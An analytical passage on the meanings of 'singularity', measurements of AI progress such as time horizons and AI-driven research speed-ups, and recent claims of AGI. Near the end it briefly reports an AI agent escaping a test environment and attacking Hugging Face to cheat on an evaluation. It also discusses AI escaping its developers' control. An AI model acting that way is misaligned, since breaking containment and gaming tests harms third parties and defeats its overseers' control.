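Unpredictability counts against supporters' forecasts as well as critics'. In his 2010 notes, Vinge says that we know no more than before about the world after the Singularity, since its top players will be beyond us. Near the end, he argues that life after the Singularity should welcome ordinary humans, because disasters can happen to anyone and humans are "the all-purpose backup". This may be true, but a supporter who relies on it can't dismiss gloomy forecasts on the ground that nobody can know.

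### Retreating to a safer meaning

In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation, the novelist Bruce Sterling (2004) called the Singularity a problem of definitions, with a lot of "sci-fi handwaving" around the word "intelligence". He said that if you don't define your terms, "it is very easy to divide by zero" and reach infinite speed.

The more serious complaint is that when a word has several meanings, its defenders can choose whichever is hardest to attack. They make a bold claim, such as a date for the singularity. When someone challenges it, they say they meant something milder, then return to the date once the criticism stops.

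Kurzweil's exchange with Kevin Kelly looks a little like this. Kelly had criticised the arguments about exponential growth in Kurzweil's book. Kurzweil (2006) began *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* by clarifying the singularity metaphor. He said it referred to the event horizon around a black hole, not to "a point of infinity", and that seeing past it was difficult but not impossible.

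This is a reasonable account of the word, and it fits a theory in which growth always stays finite, but it doesn't support the date. Kurzweil got 2045 from a growth curve, and if the curve has no special point, calling the date a horizon doesn't give it one. He would need a separate argument that the future becomes hard to predict in that particular decade.

Muehlhauser and Salamon also chose one meaning and set the others aside, but they did so at the start and accepted the consequence. Because they had declined to assume Moore's law, they couldn't use it as evidence. Their example suggests a fair standard, which is that a defender may narrow a claim at any time but should then give up whatever depended on the wider one. By this standard, Vinge's concessions to Hanson in 1998 were honest when he made them, but his later return to "unknowable" was not quite consistent with them.

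Critics can also retreat to a weaker claim. Someone may say the singularity is a fantasy but, when questioned, say they mean only that it won't happen by 2045.

The table matches each objection to the claims it affects. An asterisk marks those that bear on more than one.

| Objection | Accelerating change | Event horizon thesis | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentials end, or Moore's law is over* | Counts against dated forecasts | – | Matters if hardware is the bottleneck or the ceiling is low |
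| Kurzweil has no reason for his dates | Counts against dated forecasts | – | – |
| The complexity brake* | Counts against dated forecasts | – | Counts against it if difficulty grows faster than the machines' ability |
| Human-level AI is centuries away | Counts against Kurzweil's dates | – | Only delays the start |
| Any computer can simulate any other | – | Counts against the strong claim | – |
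| Machines can't be conscious | – | – | – |
| No computer can match human mathematicians* | Counts against human-level AI in 2029 | Rules out ordinary computers as the smarter minds | Rules out an explosion on ordinary computers |
| We are already in a singularity* | Supports the core claim | – | Weak evidence against it, if organisations count as superhuman |
| It's a religion* | A reason to check the dates | – | A reason to check the estimates, but not a refutation |
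| Nothing can become infinite | – | – | Only affects versions that predict a literal infinity |

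## Which measurements of AI progress bear on which claim

A measurement can bear on one of the three claims and have little to do with the others. Sandberg argued that curves fitted to long-run history can at best test the claim of accelerating change. He warned that even there, people can easily pick the data points that fit their expectations without noticing. His survey includes an equation by Gerald Hawkins, based on five data points, that dates the great shifts in human thinking. Each gap between shifts is a quarter as long as the one before, so the series converges on 2053.

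We can learn little about an intelligence explosion from historical data, and Forethought's estimates help to explain why. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, by its estimate, and AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends continued. Suppose AI does 1% as much research as people do this year. At those rates, total research effort would have grown by about 5% over the past year, and would grow by 28% over the next year and almost sixfold the year after. Perfect records up to today would show steady growth with a barely noticeable rise at the end.

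### Are doubling times constant, shrinking or growing?

Dated forecasts need smooth curves, so it matters whether doubling times stay constant or at least change in a regular way.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now takes longer to double than it did in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short findings from a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in October 2026 that it has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5 times a year. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, doubling in under five months, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush to buy chips. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before the next generation of chips.

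Kurzweil's curve shows how much computing $1,000 buys, whereas total chip sales also depend on how much people spend. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is quadrupling every year. Four more years at that rate would take it past $10 trillion a year, so the growth will have to slow soon. Growth in chip sales might then slow too, even if computing kept getting cheaper as Kurzweil's curve predicts.

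The length of tasks that AI can complete has increased. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes them. An AI's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, in human time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and that a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean AI can do anybody's job for a day.

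In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon was doubling every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026 with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

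So the doubling time has roughly halved, which could be the start of a steady decline or a single change of pace. A LessWrong post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, dates the change to around 2024 and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November figure doesn't yet show that slowdown, nor does it show a continuing speed-up. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one.

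Small changes in the doubling time are weak evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down, because the tasks change too. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January 2026, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models had not changed. The January and November figures, about 4.3 and 3.6 months, are too close to show that growth sped up between them.

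The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so part of the apparent speed-up around then may come from the scale. The easy stretch can't explain why the horizon kept doubling quickly from a few hours to a week.

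The trend does hold up against uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the horizons themselves were much less certain. A bias could remain if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people.

Measurements of chips and software tasks don't show whether the whole economy is speeding up. The economist William Nordhaus tested for this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). The tests depend on how easily information technology can replace other things. If the price of computing halves and people buy more than twice as much, computing takes a growing share of spending, and its rapid progress raises overall growth. If they buy less than twice as much, its share shrinks and the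 slower sectors hold growth back. Nordhaus looked for the first pattern in what consumers buy and what firms use. Among firms, that pattern would mean that machines take a rising share of income from workers and that productivity grows faster and faster. Most of the tests were negative, and Nordhaus concluded that an economic singularity was not near.

Those data are older than today's AI systems, so somebody should run the tests again. Even with new data, the tests would detect an intelligence explosion late, because it could be well under way inside a few companies before it showed up in national accounts. They are better suited to testing the broad version of accelerating change, in which technology speeds up the whole economy.

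These figures appear to support the core claim, at least within AI. The strong claim appears weaker, because two of the field's best-measured trends have changed slope within about three years, in opposite directions.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The intelligence explosion requires AI to make AI research faster, but it doesn't require progress to follow a smooth curve. The best measurement of this speed-up so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing and staff numbers. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025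 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other ways of analysing the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

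That 80% is the most important figure for a feedback loop, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

If AI doubles the pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment):

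1. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power for training. If only the software part speeds up, it has to go about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 because the measurements are uncertain.
2. Better software needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the experiments stay the same, the work has to speed up by the square of that figure, which is 4 to 9 times.
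3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own estimate. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain and it depends heavily on the assumption in the second step. The staff's figure is also open to doubt. METR complained in May about an earlier survey at Anthropic, partly because the sample was small and partly because its own research had shown that people judge such speed-ups badly.

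Measures of AI use are even harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use had recently been doubling about every month. But this figure measures an input to research, and a company could double its use of AI every month while getting only a little more done.

### A one-off speed-up and a loop

Suppose research effort doubles every year, which is just enough to offset ideas getting harder to find, so progress stays steady. AI then arrives and doubles every researcher's effort once, but doesn't improve after that. In a simple model where twice the effort brings twice the progress, the pace doubles immediately. It is only a third above the old rate after one year, 14% above it after two years and 7% after three. The doubling is equivalent to getting next year's effort a year early, so in the long run every discovery arrives one year sooner.

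In a loop, the faster progress also improves the AI, which raises research effort again, so the pace needn't fall back. Whether it holds steady or keeps rising depends on *r*, the measure of returns to research effort that Chan and colleagues use.

Anthropic's models have improved at roughly double the old rate for a year, on average. Cotra argues that AI's contribution has to keep growing to sustain the faster progress, because the human workforce is growing at about its old rate. If AI is the main reason for the doubling, its help has probably been increasing. That would be consistent with the start of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development, but it wouldn't show that the loop can run by itself.

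A jump in the scores can also look like a change of pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and suggested that the largest new model, Mythos, had brought a substantial jump, with progress afterwards 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's assessment argues against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a steeper line fits quite well. An intelligence explosion needs a line that keeps getting steeper, which neither of these patterns shows. With about a year of data and a handful of models, it's very hard to tell whether that is happening.

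METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement ("RSI") may be less than a year away. Cotra uses a similarly naive extrapolation and gets superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. However, much of the evidence for that acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers, and research also requires deciding what is worth trying.

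METR tested this directly in its November update by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Its employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If people still have to choose what to work on, that step could limit the speed of everything else. That would be a reason to expect a large but limited speed-up, unless the models' judgement improves as quickly as their coding did.

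### Following, checking and predicting

Mathematics now has the clearest examples of AI doing work that people can't follow. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about sixteen years to read it.

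Checking the proof took a day. On 21 November, after several independent checks, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). To accept the result, people have to trust the checking program and make sure that the statement it checked is the Riemann hypothesis, but the program and the statement are both tiny compared with the proof.

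Most number theorists had also long believed the hypothesis to be true, so they had predicted the result in the sense that matters most. They couldn't have written the proof in advance, just as a weak chess player can't predict Kasparov's moves.

People can therefore check a result, and even have predicted it, without being able to follow it. The strong event horizon thesis is about prediction, so a proof that nobody can read does little to support it. The proof is better evidence for Vinge's milder 1998 wording, that progress would become less understandable than past advances. Even this difficulty may be partly temporary, since a version of 76,000 lines appeared five days after the first, and the same imaginary reader could finish it in under a month. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions with computer checks, which he reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of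 the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Most research doesn't come with a computer-checked proof, so people usually check a result by following the reasoning. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may now submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. The public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, still showed 1,665 papers in November 2026, about twice as many as each of the two previous meetings drew.

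The committee asks for videos, so it evidently believes that authors can understand these papers if they make the effort. Time and attention are scarce at STOC. That supports Sullivan's complaint that we may face minds too fast for us more than minds we can't understand at all. Speed is still a serious problem, because reviewers who run out of time will let mistakes through, even ones they could have found with more time.

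Checking may be much harder outside mathematics. Economic plans have no equivalent of Lean, and by the time people could see whether a plan had worked, it would be too late to reject it.

### How forecasts have done

Forecasts with stated probabilities allow a more direct test of prediction. In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance that it would be above about 40. By early March a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought the forecast much too conservative. The working week that GPT-6 Astra reached by November is about 40 hours, at the upper edge of the range. (The comparison is rough, since METR had changed the tasks by then.)

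The forecast was too low, but it was not a bad miss, because even a forecaster whose ranges are accurate should see one result in five above the upper end of the range.

A forecast about what models can do without writing out their reasoning was less accurate. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to project that models working this way would handle 7-minute tasks by 2028 and 30-minute tasks by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra can probably already handle tasks of 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is uncertain because the model did so well on the tests.

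Two forecasts are a very small sample. Both extended a trend and underestimated progress, which is the mistake people make according to the core claim of accelerating change. They are a weak test of the event horizon thesis, because they predict how capable the next systems will be, while the thesis is about what minds smarter than ours will do.

### Where the strong claims disagree

Some possible observations would separate the strong claims, because each leads people to expect something different.

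| Observation | Accelerating change | Event horizon thesis | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace of progress once AI does nearly all AI research | The old trend continues | No outcome is more likely than another | Each doubling takes less time than the last |
| AI progress during a long halt in chip improvements | It falls behind schedule | No forecast | It can still speed up, through better software |
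| Scores of forecasts made today about the years after smarter-than-human AI | Trend forecasts do well | Nothing beats guessing | Trend forecasts are too low |

The second row is the easiest to track for now. Since 2023, growth in chip sales has slowed while task lengths have grown faster, which is slight evidence that software drove recent progress. But companies may have found better uses for their chips, and sales were still growing 2.5-fold a year. A real test would require hardware growth to almost stop.

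The first row can't be measured until AI can do the parts of research that require judgement. We can't tell from present data whether the loop would then run away or die out, because the two outcomes look almost the same in the early rounds.

METR could get earlier evidence by repeating its assessment in October 2027. If AI gave Anthropic's research a one-time boost, the pace should by then have fallen well back towards the old rate, whereas a runaway feedback loop should have raised it well above double. A pace still about double would leave the question open. The measurement will also need to be more precise, because an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with either a slowing or an accelerating pace.

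## The terms that partly replaced "singularity"

People who measure how much AI speeds up AI research mostly don't use the word "singularity". Cotra writes about superintelligence, Mowshowitz about recursive self-improvement, and Chan and colleagues about an intelligence explosion. Writers at AISafety.info, a website for newcomers to AI safety, say that people have used "singularity" inconsistently and that it is "no longer in much use by the AI alignment community". (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) The writers give no counts, so their claim is an informed impression.

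### Bostrom's reasons for dropping it

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) sets aside the term "singularity" because people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and it had picked up an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura" of utopian hopes about technology. He thought he could be clearer without it.

Bostrom could have dealt with the confusion by defining "singularity", as he had wanted Vinge to do in 1998, but a definition wouldn't have stopped readers from associating the word with prophecy.

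Bostrom dropped the claim about accelerating change along with the word. The chapter opens with Hanson's growth modes, and Bostrom notes that one more speed-up of the same size would make the world economy double about every two weeks. But he places little weight on this, and says the case for taking machine intelligence seriously doesn't have to rely on fitting curves. He kept the intelligence explosion, particularly the superintelligence it might produce, and most of his argument would hold even if growth curves predicted nothing.

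### The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI

The Singularity Institute, the best-known organisation with "Singularity" in its name, had dropped the word a year earlier to avoid confusion with Singularity University, a teaching organisation that Kurzweil co-founded. In December 2012 the institute handed over its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University and agreed to change its own name. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

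MIRI (2013) announced its new name without complaining about the many meanings of "singularity". It mentioned that staff and supporters had positive associations with the old name and would find any new one strange for a time. In MIRI's market research, researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and warned that an organisation's activities can change. MIRI therefore considered it an advantage that the new name didn't describe its work in detail, and pointed out that the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory also have very general names.

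MIRI's activities were changing at the time. The Center for Applied Rationality had taken over its training in reasoning, which left MIRI with research alone. MIRI's post introducing its new website describes a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. The address changed from Singularity.org to Intelligence.org, but the site kept an archive of the Summits. MIRI's mission was still to make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

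Some supporters welcomed the change for their own reasons. *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a LessWrong post reporting the change, said that "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations". The institute's stated reason, however, was the agreement with Singularity University.

As a result, the name and the conference went to an organisation linked to Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of accelerating change. The institute that had argued for an intelligence explosion continued under a new name that doesn't refer to the future.

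### An outcome, a level, an effect and a mechanism

*Superintelligence* refers to an outcome, regardless of how it came about or how long it took. The term covers an enhanced brain as well as a machine.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) refers to a level of ability. "General" distinguishes such a system from a program like Deep Blue, which could only play chess. In 2016 Wikipedia defined AGI as a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can. Some surveys of researchers instead used the term "high-level machine intelligence", which only has to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Several AI companies have made AGI their goal.

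*Transformative AI* is defined by its effect. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to decide which developments in AI deserved its attention. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explains that he began by asking what the most significant developments in history were and whether anything in AI could compare. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

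He admitted that this left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition, which a system meets if it fits any one of three descriptions:

- It can do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that people eventually credit with such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, for about what it would cost to employ people.
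- It is a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

None of these requires a mind like ours. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could qualify even if it was very bad at everything else. Karnofsky wanted to include such systems partly because their risks and benefits might differ from those of superintelligence. His forecast that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years also depended on counting these systems among the many ways to get there. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* page likewise distinguishes "transformative AI", which describes an AI's effect on the world, from terms that describe what an AI can do.

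*Intelligence explosion* still names a mechanism. Davidson and colleagues apply it to feedback loops in software, chips and factories, some of which would take years to complete. According to AISafety.info, Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely" even though he predicts a slow takeoff. The term therefore doesn't imply a sudden change, and writers use separate terms for takeoff speeds.

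The next table shows how each term relates to the three claims. "Drops" means the term has nothing to do with the claim. "Undecided" means the term names something relevant to the claim but doesn't imply that the claim is true.

| Term | Accelerating change | Event horizon thesis | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Drops | Undecided: greater minds would exist, but people might still predict a good deal | Undecided: people might build one without a loop |
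| AGI | Drops | Drops, unless AGI has to be smarter than people | Undecided: AGI might start a loop |
| Transformative AI | Undecided: the change would be huge but needn't continue a trend | Drops | Undecided: a loop is one possible cause |
| Intelligence explosion | Undecided: a loop needn't follow past curves | Undecided | Keeps |

Only one of these terms expresses a whole claim, and none expresses the claim about prediction. Arbital's "Vingean uncertainty" comes closest, but it describes a situation in which people can't predict a smarter agent's exact actions but can still expect it to succeed. "Singularity" is still the only common word for the view that the future after superintelligence is completely unknowable.

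### Has AGI arrived?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model qualified as AGI. He left it to readers to decide for themselves, but added, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He was less definite when asked whether this was a formal declaration. According to an account of the briefing quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and pointed out that it no longer triggered anything in a contract. An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had given AGI legal consequences.

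Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia agreed a few days later that "AGI has arrived" with Astra, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). But Huang had already announced the arrival of AGI in March, according to *马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), so if he was right then, Astra can't have brought it about.

Other people gave different answers, largely because they were using different definitions. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was still two to three years away, according to the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests meant to measure the gap between current AI and AGI, had tested Astra and declined to call it AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

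| Who | What AGI means | Has it arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | – |
| OpenAI, elsewhere | AI systems that are generally smarter than people | Yes, according to Brockman |
| ARC Prize | The ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can | "We are not claiming" so |
| Hassabis | A system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | No, it is two to three years away |

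Brockman and Hassabis could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because a system could be smarter than people in general while lacking some human ability. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he was sure someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such thing would mean that Astra isn't AGI under Hassabis's definition, but it would hardly matter under OpenAI's charter unless it stopped Astra from doing a lot of paid work.

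Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to both of OpenAI's definitions. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. "Generally smarter than humans", she said, doesn't specify which humans, at what tasks, or with what tools and memory.

Memory, which she had asked about, made a large difference to ARC Prize's results. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. With the foundation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, Astra scored at most 62.7%. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, the same model scored up to 99.9%. ARC Prize thinks a real AGI should manage with the standard software. One could reasonably reply that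 people don't have to forget their reasoning between moves.

Astra also did well on efficiency, which is part of ARC Prize's definition. In the more generous set-up, it needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. But its definition requires the ability to learn *any* human skill, and these games have fixed rules and clear goals. Co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

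The definitions of AGI in the table all concern what a machine can do, so a good performance test provides some evidence under any of them. For that reason, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman seems too harsh in calling AGI "an irrelevant marketing term". The meanings of "singularity" have less in common, since a test score shows very little about whether growth curves are smooth.

### Revolutions and explosions

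"Transformative AI" has caused confusion too. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it unless they already knew the organisation's work. He partly blames talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

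The chart helps readers judge the size of the change but not recognise it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares several definitions and finds it far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would involve. Defining a technology by its effect is also difficult because the effect may come long after the cause. Somebody in 1780 could have examined a steam engine closely without learning what it would do to the world. Under the first description on Karnofsky's list, people might have transformative AI for years before they could be sure of it, whereas they can test a system's abilities as soon as they have it.

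Even "intelligence explosion" doesn't always refer to a mechanism. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, lists "intelligence explosion, singularity, fast takeoff" as names for machine intelligence surpassing human intelligence. Machines could reach that outcome slowly, with people making all the improvements.

Some predictions of sudden AI progress no longer depend on recursive self-improvement. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvements by human engineers may produce large enough leaps in ability before any recursive self-improvement happens. MIRI's Nate Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for an AI quickly learning to apply its abilities in many new areas, which could also happen without the AI improving itself. These scenarios could be as sudden as the one Yudkowsky described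 in 2007, but calling them intelligence explosions would be misleading because they don't require a self-improvement loop.

### The word comes back

AISafety.info's remark about "singularity" falling out of use applies to people who work on alignment. Since 2025, people who run AI companies have brought the word back into the news.

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He probably meant a point of no return. He can't have meant that the future was unpredictable, because the essay is full of predictions. He correctly expected systems that could find new insights in 2026, and thought robots that could do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. The event horizon metaphor also fits his remark that things were so far "much less weird" than they should be, since a traveller falling into a very large black hole notices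 nothing at the horizon.

The journalist Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took "event horizon" to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. This applies a term for the limit of prediction to the intelligence explosion. Altman discusses self-improvement more cautiously. He writes that researchers are using AI to build better AI, and calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguishes from an AI that updates its own code without help.

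Altman mainly uses "singularity" to mean accelerating change. He writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit", along an exponential that looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is "one smooth curve". Modis and Felten's reader would agree that an exponential looks the same from every point, but then no point on it can be an event horizon. Altman also imagines doing a decade's research in a year, or even a month, which would be 10 or 120 times as fast. If the speed of progress doubled every ten years, as Kurzweil once assumed, reaching those speeds would take about 33 and 69 years. Reaching them much sooner would require the curve to bend sharply upwards, as it would in an intelligence explosion.

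Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the phrase "a singularity story" in the full title of Clark (2026), published in *Import AI 458* in May 2026. In the same issue, he writes that people might soon build an AI "smart enough to develop its own successor" and so start a process of recursive self-improvement. This is essentially Good's argument.

Hassabis's use of "singularity" is harder to classify. IT之家 reports that in May 2026 he described AI as an early form of the singularity. A month later, according to 澎湃新闻, he predicted that AGI would have ten times the effect of the industrial revolution at ten times the speed, with a century of change in a decade. If he meant the same thing both times, he was using "singularity" to mean an effect of AI, much like Karnofsky's "transformative AI" but larger.

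Altman said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and added, "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 essay, because a smooth curve has no such moment. Altman seems to have been thinking about superintelligence and the economy. On the same podcast, he estimated that AI could already automate 30–40% of the work people do, and called this the biggest economic change since the industrial revolution. Even if the estimate is right, it is below the half that Karnofsky's second description requires.

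The week before, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this wasn't the singularity. In his view, people would also have to lose control of an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, whereas OpenAI could shut its models down. IT之家 similarly defines the singularity as AI improving itself faster than people can monitor and control it, and credits the idea to Kurzweil's 2005 book. Loss of control isn't part of any of the three claims, or of Sandberg's nine meanings. It is a serious danger, but an AI could escape from its developers without being smarter than they are.

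Elon Musk joined in that week, writing "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances that included the Hugging Face attack. In a post that IT之家 dates to 31 July, he explained that AI had already surpassed humans in many ways. That is a weaker version of superintelligence, and by that standard people could have announced the singularity when computers became better than humans at chess and arithmetic.

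On 22 November 2026 Musk welcomed people to the singularity in two posts, for different reasons. One was about new self-driving software that was supposedly 25 times safer, according to a news item that srmanuel (2026) copied to an online forum in *Welcome to the Singularity*. This is fast progress in one product, so accelerating change is the closest of the three meanings, if any of them fits. The other post, which is also the headline of Mark's (2026) blog post *Elon Musk*, announced that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived".

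That announcement is premature by the usual definition of superintelligence, which requires AI to be far better than people in nearly every field. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but leading models still couldn't design evaluations that METR's staff considered useful.
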